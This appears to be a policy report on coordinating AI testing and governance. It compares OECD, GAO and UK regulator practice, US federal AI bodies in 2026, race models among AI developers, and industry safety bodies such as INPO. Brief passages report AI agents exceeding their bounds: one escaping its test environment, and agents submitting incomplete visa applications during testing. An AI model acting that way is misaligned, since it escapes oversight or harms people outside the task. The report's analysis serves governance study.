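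Almost 99% of the savings the OECD estimates come from companies not having to repeat or run tests. Shared formats for applications and reviews account for only about 1%, mainly because preparing an application costs a company €236,500, while testing the pesticide costs €21.5 million. Likewise, a common form for AI developers would save a much smaller share of the cost of an evaluation than of the cost of an incident report.

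However, the OECD's figures can't show how much of the saving comes from the legal duty. The OECD assumed that regulators would accept 65–70% of foreign data even without the system, and that they would reject the rest because of differences in method. On that reasoning, shared guidelines alone might produce much of the saving. The duty still matters to a company about to spend €21.5 million, because the company can be confident in advance that regulators will accept the results. The ICH's experience suggests that shared requirements without such a duty leave some duplication, although drug regulators also have better reasons to ask for local evidence.

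Meetings are still necessary, because somebody has to write the methods and keep them current. The OECD has added about 45 test guidelines since 2008 and revised or corrected another 51. But members don't need to meet constantly. Countries' spending on participation fell by 68% between the OECD's 2010 and 2019 reports, as conference calls replaced many meetings, while the estimated savings grew. The growth in savings doesn't prove that the meetings were unnecessary, since the OECD's formula for savings doesn't take meetings into account. The cluster evaluation provides more direct evidence that a good database can reveal duplication that people in a meeting would miss.

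AI institutes could copy the most useful feature of the chemicals system, which is that a regulator accepts the data and then draws its own conclusions. One institute could run an agreed test and share the transcripts and scores, and each of the others could decide what the results meant for its own country. The Network's guidance on automated tests is a start, but members have no duty to accept one another's results, and no inspectors check how an evaluator ran a test.

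Guidelines for AI tests would be much harder to keep current than those for chemicals. A skin irritation test can stay useful for many years, but an AI test may not outlast one generation of models. Institutes would probably do best to accept one another's results only on routine, well-understood tests, and to use the time saved to look for hazards that no shared guideline covers yet.

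## How well do agencies of one government coordinate?

The agencies of one national government have a superior who can order them to stop repeating each other's work, and a legislature that controls their money. The members of the OECD and the Network have neither. Such authority is not enough to prevent duplication, since American auditors find new cases among their own government's agencies every year.

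### GAO's yearly search

A 2010 law requires GAO to look for federal programmes with duplicate goals or activities and to report on them every year. GAO builds each report from audits it has already published, and includes only cases where it sees room for improvement. Its 2026 report covers 38 new subjects, of which 17 concern fragmentation, overlap or duplication and 21 concern ways to save or collect money. In one case, the Defense Department had 23 cybersecurity service providers doing largely the same work for different parts of the department.

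GAO is tracking 2,148 recommendations made since 2011. By March 2026, agencies and Congress had carried out 72% of them fully and 6% partly. Agencies had fully carried out 74% of the recommendations addressed to them, and Congress 43% of those addressed to it. These figures exclude 165 recommendations that GAO dropped because circumstances had changed. Including them would lower the overall share fully carried out to about 66%.

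GAO's estimate of $774 billion in benefits is a rough total of figures that cover different periods and were calculated using different methods. GAO breaks the total down by area of government, so it doesn't show how much came from merging programmes. GAO's ten examples, worth $288.4 billion together, give some indication of that share.

| What produced the saving | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Tighter spending limits on state Medicaid experiments | 169.8 |
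| Agencies buying goods and services together | 48.8 |
| Fraud and eligibility checks on two pandemic loan programmes | 31.6 |
| Cheaper or faster treatment of nuclear waste | 12.5 |
| Lower payments to crop insurers | 11.5 |
| Fewer mistaken payments | 7.9 |
| One agency developing missile-tracking satellites instead of two | 3.8 |
| Lower payments to private Medicare plans | 2.5 |

Only the satellite agreement, which accounts for 1.3% of the money in these examples, is explicitly about avoiding duplicate work. Joint buying, which is also a kind of coordination, accounts for another 17%. None of the examples is a full merger of two programmes. GAO did not choose the examples to be representative, so the proportions could differ in the full total. But most of the money in these examples came from changing payment rules and checking claims, so the $774 billion is poor evidence of how much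 governments save by removing duplication.

### Eight practices for working together

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) recommends eight practices to agencies that share a problem:

1. Define the outcome they all want.
2. Track progress and hold each other accountable.
3. Bridge differences in culture, including terminology.
4. Choose leaders and keep leadership in place.
5. Make clear who does what.
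6. Include everyone whose help they need.
7. Pool money, staff and information.
8. Put the arrangement in writing and keep it up to date.

The third practice can be as simple as agreeing on a definition. GAO found that the Energy Department's 16 nuclear cleanup sites needed a common definition of "research and development" before they could coordinate that work.

The satellite case shows several of these practices working. The Missile Defense Agency and the Space Development Agency, both part of the Defense Department, risked developing similar satellites. In August 2022 they signed an agreement under which the Missile Defense Agency sets the requirements, the Space Development Agency delivers the satellites, and a combined office manages the work. The $3.8 billion saving covers 2023 to 2029, so part of it is still a forecast.

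Thirteen federal agencies, including the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission, work to counter consumer scams, but they have no common strategy and don't work together to collect data. As a result, the government has no single estimate of how many people scams affect. The Government Accountability Office recommended that the FBI lead the writing of a strategy, but the recommendation was still open in 2026.

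The practices are sensible, but these cases can't prove that they work. The thirteen scam agencies had a much harder job to begin with, because they had 78 possible pairs to coordinate, compared with one pair for two agencies. GAO's earlier study, *Managing for Results*, has a similar weakness. GAO examined four groups that already met its standards, including one on homelessness. To show that the practices work, it would also need to look at groups that followed the same advice and failed.

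### Britain's forum of regulators

Britain's main digital regulators are independent of ministers, so ministers can't simply order them to cooperate. In 2020 the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the privacy regulator (now the Information Commission) set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Financial Conduct Authority became a full member in 2021. The forum is voluntary and each member keeps its own powers, but the four share a yearly workplan and some staff.

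One of the DRCF's goals is to resolve tensions between its four regulators' rules. For example, a competition regulator might want a large company to share data with smaller rivals, while a privacy regulator might want it to share less. The other goals are to work together on common problems and to build expertise. In April, the DRCF (2026) published its 2026/27 workplan, which includes research into what consumers think about AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing them. A new Research Lab will coordinate the four regulators' research plans.

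The public evidence on what the forum has achieved comes mostly from the forum itself. DRCF's *Annual Reports* (2026) lists what the regulators produced together: shared research, a conference on responsible generative AI, papers on AI agents and AI adoption, and an "innovation hub". It doesn't show whether companies now receive fewer conflicting instructions, or whether any regulator dropped a project because another was already doing it. A count of how often two members asked the same company for the same information, before and after 2020, would be better evidence.

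Britain plans to abolish its Payment Systems Regulator and move the work to the Financial Conduct Authority, partly to remove overlapping requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). This merger makes sense because the two bodies have closely related rules for the same industry. Merging the privacy and competition regulators would be riskier, because one organisation would then weigh privacy against competition internally, and the public might never learn that the two goals had conflicted.

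### Who tests AI models for the US government?

In May 2026 the American centre, then still called CAISI, appeared to be in charge of federal AI testing. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. It also ran the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from defence, energy, health and other agencies. Evaluators from those agencies could join the centre's tests, so they could study a model without each negotiating separately with its developer.

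On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second process. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA must develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release those models to trusted partners. NIST, which houses the centre, is only consulted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

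Both processes cover cybersecurity. The centre also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, which the classified measurements don't cover. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on the centre's existing evaluations, which would reduce repetition. But some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same sources said that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among those who told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order.

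Other programmes grew over the summer. In July NIST launched a separate platform that grades models in selected areas using data available nowhere else (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

A second cyber test could be worth having. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. The Commerce Department's centre could also provide some of that check, since it has its own testers and agreements with developers.

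A warning from the centre may have no effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Transformer reports that people close to the president made the decision and that the centre's tests had little influence on it, even though the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

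### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced another body to coordinate all of this work, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Trump's announcement, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the force reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

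| Body | Job | Answers to | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testing centre, formerly CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Commerce Department, and informally a White House office | None |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA, under the June order | Assess hacking abilities in secret | Their own leaders and the president | None under the voluntary scheme |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and recommends policy | The president and his chief of staff | None of its own |
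| Justice Department task force | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits involving AI | Attorney General | Can act through prosecutors and the courts |

Below the president, Clayton comes closest to leading federal AI policy, but he has limited authority over the agencies involved. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent among the force's members, and Clayton can't give any of them orders. As intelligence chief, he has some oversight of the NSA, but the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the testing centre is part of Commerce. If two of these departments disagree about who should test a model, the question goes to Trump or Wiles.

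Under its charter, the force must review how the government learns about AI incidents and recommend improvements, including ones that need no new law. Clayton has since described a stronger role. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that the force is considering mandatory incident reports. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during testing, he said, the government immediately told the company to help those affected fix their systems. Companies that need the administration's goodwill may well obey such an instruction, but the force would need another agency's legal powers to compel one that refused.

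It also has little time. Its report is due within 120 days of its creation, around 1 February 2027. The administration can then extend its work or hand it to a permanent agency.

Coordinating bodies are already multiplying. The Justice Department created its own AI task force in a memorandum dated 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will keep the department's offices from interfering with one another's cases and will be the main contact for Clayton's force. It also absorbs the work of an AI task force the department announced in January. This arrangement is reasonable if it gives Clayton one office to call instead of dozens. But prosecutors only have to tell the task force about a new investigation when it asks, so it may learn of a conflict late.

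### Committees in Congress

Congress has a similar problem, because several of its committees claim part of AI policy. A *select committee* would let one chamber handle the subject in one place, and a *joint committee* would include members of both chambers.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. In November some Democrats who expect to lead existing committees were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but on 1 December his party re-elected Chuck Schumer as its leader instead of him. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea.

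The committee leaders have a reasonable case, because a committee that has spent years on cybersecurity or banking knows things that a new one would have to learn. They also have an interest in the outcome, since control of a subject brings them hearings, publicity and influence over bills. They would lose some of that if a new committee took over AI. A new committee that left their powers alone would be one more asking the same executives to testify.

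House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to assess AI incidents as they happen. A caucus has no formal power over legislation, which probably explains why it was easier to create than a committee.

### Why a common superior is not enough

A common superior is most useful when agencies disagree about who should do a job, because one decision can settle the dispute. Central control of budgets helps too. The White House budget office set targets for agencies to buy through shared contracts and made them report their progress. It estimates that this saved $48.8 billion in five years.

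But a superior has to keep paying attention. The Department of Homeland Security has been trying to replace its duplicate personnel systems since 2003 and has spent at least $262 million. Officials recently estimated that it still had 89 such systems, though they had not checked the number. The Department of Health and Human Services runs one programme that prepares local health departments for emergencies and another that prepares hospitals. Before 2020 the two had formal ways to coordinate, such as written agreements or joint exercises. GAO found in February 2026 that they no longer did, even though the department had controlled both programmes throughout.

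Superiors can also create overlap. Within weeks of Lutnick's centre announcing its role as the industry's main contact, Trump gave much of its cyber work to a second group of agencies. He may have had good reasons to want security officials more involved, but he could still have told them to use the centre's tests, or told the centre to leave cybersecurity to them.

The government cannot merge programmes it does not know about. Federal law has required a complete inventory of government programmes since 2011. The budget office's version lists more than 2,600, but it fails 13 of the law's 20 requirements and leaves out defence programmes, so it would probably omit the NSA's model testing even if it included every civilian AI test. A confidential list of which agencies had tested which models, and for what, would be much easier to compile, and Clayton's force could ask for one before its report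 is due.

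## What changes when the members are competing companies?

The regulators and institutes described so far may guard their budgets and powers, but one's success doesn't put another out of business. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors, so a promise that slows one down can benefit its rivals. An organisation of developers therefore needs cooperation from members who could profit by breaking its rules.

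### Governments and companies as members

| | Government | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Security, public trust and influence over the rules | Revenue and a lead over rivals, without a disaster or scandal |
| What it can hide | Secret test results and intelligence | Unreleased models, research progress and internal incidents |
| What others can make it do | Little that it has not agreed to | Whatever the law requires where it does business |
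| What it loses by leaving | Other members' results and a say in shared methods | Shared warnings and some reputation, though it may gain speed |

Companies are easier to compel than governments, but only when a government is compelling them. The harshest penalty available to a body run by developers alone is usually expulsion, which is a weak threat to a company that wants to leave. A government that left the Network would gain little in return for what it gave up, whereas a developer that left a strict industry body might release its next model sooner.

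Governments compete too, most obviously the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models their rivalry as a series of strategic interactions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a lagging one, and argues that self-interest could lead both to accept a moratorium.

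### A game with two developers

Suppose that two developers each choose between caution, which means finishing their safety work before release, and racing. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been cautious. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

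A fine can change the result. If a regulator catches a racing firm with probability *p* and fines it *F*, the expected payoff from racing is 4 − pF against a cautious rival and 1 − pF against a racing one. Caution is better in both cases if pF is greater than 1. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine has to be above 4, which is more than the entire payoff from racing against a cautious rival. With a 5% chance, it has to be above 20, and a company may not have that much to lose.

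Firms can also punish each other if they play repeatedly. Suppose each firm is cautious until the other races, and then races forever. Let δ (delta) be the weight a firm gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. Its two options are worth:

Cautious forever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Racing now: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Caution is at least as good as racing if δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3, and most companies care about the future more than that. But if the prize for racing alone rises from 4 to 10, the threshold rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1) = 7/9. The expected penalty needed to make caution the better choice whatever the rival does also rises, from above 1 to above 7. The companies would then average 5 a round by taking turns to race, more than the 3 they would each get if both were cautious, so a stable agreement between them might not be safe.

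Retaliation also requires a later round. A developer that expects its next model to settle the contest has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards.

Caution also depends on firms noticing when a rival races. If a firm can race for two rounds before its rival responds, the condition in the original game becomes δ² ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.58. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same problem in a more detailed model, in which two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. The threat of permanent racing can sustain caution only if both firms would earn more by holding back together than by racing together. When a firm's new models stay hidden until release, it can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, which makes caution harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators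 working inside the companies could help rivals react sooner.

### More firms, unequal leads and harm to outsiders

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two players, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing alongside the United States and China. More participants generally make things worse. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they devote a larger share to speed when the industry is more fragmented. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though they expect to lose on average from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over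 safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how large the effect could be. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance. The labs race because each wants the prize for itself but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Gan fitted the model to the 18 months and the 75%, which come from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate a mechanism rather than predict outcomes.

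A firm that is behind may behave differently from one that is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups.

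Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The response to an opponent's unsafe move was the more robust finding. The effect of being behind or ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt rivals.

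The two-firm game also leaves out everyone else. If mutual racing exposes the public to an expected loss of 10, the total payoff falls from a gain of 2 to a loss of 8, but neither firm has any new reason to slow down. Firms may therefore judge a risk too small to justify caution even when the public would find it unacceptable.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

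A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. Teams stop cutting when these effects balance, at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, they keep full safety. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because its own cuts are less likely to cause a disaster.

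The three researchers also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions, and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
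| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity helps a great deal. If e falls to 0.5, the risk with five uninformed teams drops from 60% to 20%.

Surprisingly, the race is generally more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability, because the leader cuts safety precautions unless it is well ahead of the second team. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams with this information can be safer than teams that know only their own capability. Armstrong and his co-authors also warned that secrecy can damage the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

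That last point helps explain why Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, so they can't punish anyone later, and learning that a rival is close only tempts them to take more risk. Firms that choose repeatedly need to see what their rivals are doing in order to respond. Frontier developers release models several times a year, so the repeated model is more realistic for now.

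### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that competition could lead to a race to the bottom on safety but argued that companies and governments can change the incentives. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom. The three suggested that regulation, liability and customers' choices have made it expensive for companies in older industries to sell unsafe products.

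They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to payoffs in the two-firm game: a higher reward for mutual caution (the 3), a smaller loss for being cautious alone (the 0), a smaller gain from racing alone (the 4) and a worse result when everyone races (the 1). The fifth is trust, which they define as a firm's confidence that others will cooperate.

Trust doesn't help in the original game, because racing has the higher payoff even if a firm is certain that its rival will be cautious. But if lawsuits and lost customers reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2, the game becomes a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. A firm that thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *t* now expects 3*t* from caution and 1 + *t* from racing, so caution is better if *t* is above one half. A coordinating body can then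 achieve a lot just by reassuring its members that the others will be cautious.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the race is already a stag hunt if disaster is likely enough or bad enough. If a leader believes a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, likewise find that when the risk is high compared with the profit from going further, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. They quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused.

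These arguments depend on what developers believe about the danger. If one leading developer puts the risk at 20% and another at 1%, the second may race regardless, and the first then has reason to race too. Shared evidence about risk could help cooperation more than promises of goodwill.

Askell and her co-authors recognised that the usual incentives are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, regulators may lack the knowledge to write good rules, and a company can't pay for damage worth more than it owns. They also pointed out that escaping such a game isn't always good for the public. Companies in a price war would all like to stop, but their customers benefit from the low prices.

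### Which information to share

Some safety information helps every developer and reveals little about who is ahead. Examples include a warning about a way around models' safeguards, a better method for finding hidden misbehaviour, and an account of how an agent escaped from its test environment. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that sharing such methods helps labs avoid duplicating work, and that sharing incidents keeps them from repeating one another's mistakes.

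An unreleased model's test scores, a training schedule or a new technique for making models more capable can show rivals that a developer is ahead. They may respond by cutting safety work to catch up, and a developer that expects this will share as little as possible. Competition authorities also worry, for different reasons, about rivals exchanging such information.

Some safety information also reveals a developer's competitive position. If a developer warns others that its unreleased model can design a dangerous pathogen, the warning helps them prepare but also reveals how advanced the model is. An independent evaluator could describe the danger and the recommended safeguards without naming the developer or giving its scores. Members also need to know whether each of them is keeping to an agreement, and the evaluator could tell them this without revealing who is ahead.

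Labs could also publish all their capability findings. In Gan's model, if every lab did this at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan accepts that real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign competitors. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, so it leaves out the harm that people could do with the published findings.

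### Free riding

A *free rider* benefits from something without helping to pay for it. Suppose a safety tool costs $20 million to develop and would save each of five developers $8 million. Together they would save $40 million, but a developer that paid alone would lose $12 million, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Membership fees of $4 million each would solve the problem if all five joined. The body could keep the tool from developers that didn't pay, but their models would then be less safe, and the public would bear some of that risk.

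Developers can free ride on caution as well. When one lab slows down, it reduces the danger for everyone but bears most of the commercial cost. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down too if the first firm can convincingly commit to doing so. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partially, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would prefer to stop only after seeing its rival stop. Faster detection can initially make this worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, and it helps only once it is fast enough.

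### Shutting out smaller firms

Complying with safety rules often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $10 million evaluation is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $50 million. An industry body can unintentionally exclude smaller firms through high fees or standards written for companies with large safety teams. Those firms then don't receive its warnings, although they may need them most. Felstead suggests that labs could share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller ones take part.

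Large firms may also exclude rivals on purpose. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention in AI could mainly protect established companies and their profits. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects that racing will lead to more lobbying for deregulation and that large providers will set standards in practice as a result. Another suggests that developers form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to set minimum standards and police one another. The insurer would have a financial reason to look for danger, but its owners could refuse to cover a newcomer.

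A company may ask for regulation to block competitors. It may also support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up, as Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago. Both motives can lead a company to support the same rule, and the race models make the motives harder to separate because most of these models imply that fewer competitors would be safer. That conclusion suits the largest developers, and the models mostly leave out what customers would lose from weaker competition.

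It is better to judge a rule by its content than by its supporters' motives. A rule deserves suspicion if its authors already comply with it and newcomers can't afford to. It is easier to defend if it applies only to models capable of serious harm and requires its authors to change what they do. For example, the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare small developers its heaviest duties. An industry body could likewise avoid favouring established companies by basing fees on revenue, sending urgent warnings to non-members, and letting someone other than its members decide who may join.

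## How have standing bodies of rival firms performed in other industries?

Companies in several other industries have set up permanent bodies with their rivals. Economists have tested the chemical industry's programme with data on thousands of plants. The nuclear industry's programme has a better reputation but is much harder to test. The table compares five such bodies.

| Body | Who checks members | Strongest pressure on a member | Role of the state |
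|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), 1979 | Teams that include staff from other plants | An appeal to the company's board, or a report to the regulator | A regulator can shut plants down |
| Sematech (computer chips), 1987 | Not applicable, as its job was research | Not applicable | Subsidy of $100 million a year |
| Responsible Care (chemicals), 1989 | The members themselves, joined by outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion | Ordinary safety and environmental law |
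| Information-sharing centres, from 1999 | Usually nobody | Loss of membership | Encouragement, and a parallel government scheme |
| FINRA (US brokers), 2007 | Its own examiners | Fines and expulsion | A regulator oversees it |

### Nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study that found that electric utilities' shares fell as a group. Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its first chairman said that each of them had become "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), an account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, takes its title from this idea.

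American reactor owners can also owe money for one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the first layer of insurance, every owner pays a *retrospective premium* towards the rest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has reported to Congress on the burden larger premiums could create.

INPO's teams inspect plants on site. Members help develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. The reports are confidential, though a plant's rating affects its insurance costs. If a company doesn't fix a problem, INPO can take the matter as high as the company's board, and its pressure has led to shutdowns and changes of leadership. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and it gained authority only after senior executives reviewed how it was working.

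Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, as saying that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. According to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, members elect INPO's board each year, and it consists of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies.

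Plant owners take INPO's advice more seriously because they know that if they ignore a confidential warning, the NRC may step in, and it can stop them from selling electricity. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

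Rees considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Jeff Place of INPO called the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), but he gave most of the credit to the companies' own teams.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because regulators, insurers and plant owners all responded to the same accident and no comparable group of American plants exists outside INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm joins such a programme at about the same time, which makes its effects hard to identify.

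INPO and the NRC have also missed or tolerated serious danger. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an emergency order to close it for inspection. The NRC had the power to close the plant, but senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances. Workers who checked the reactor the following February found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel vessel, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. INPO had existed for more than 20 years by then.

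### Chemical plants

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The main American trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contain more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

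The codes require companies to follow certain practices but don't set targets for results. One code requires "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. Originally, each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote.

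King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than non-members. They used the government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its part of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions. They then estimated:

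Improvement = β′x + δ × Member + ε

Here *x* stands for characteristics such as size and previous emissions, ε for everything the model leaves out, and δ for the difference associated with membership. A positive δ would mean that members improved faster.

King and Lenox found a negative δ. They also found that members had been dirtier than similar firms to begin with, and suggest that weak performers may join because membership makes them look like everyone else and gives them a defence if something goes wrong.

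The negative result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method depends heavily on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years. A trade association could present that fall as its own success, even though only non-members' reductions sped up after 1990. King and Lenox offer one explanation more favourable to the programme, that it may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

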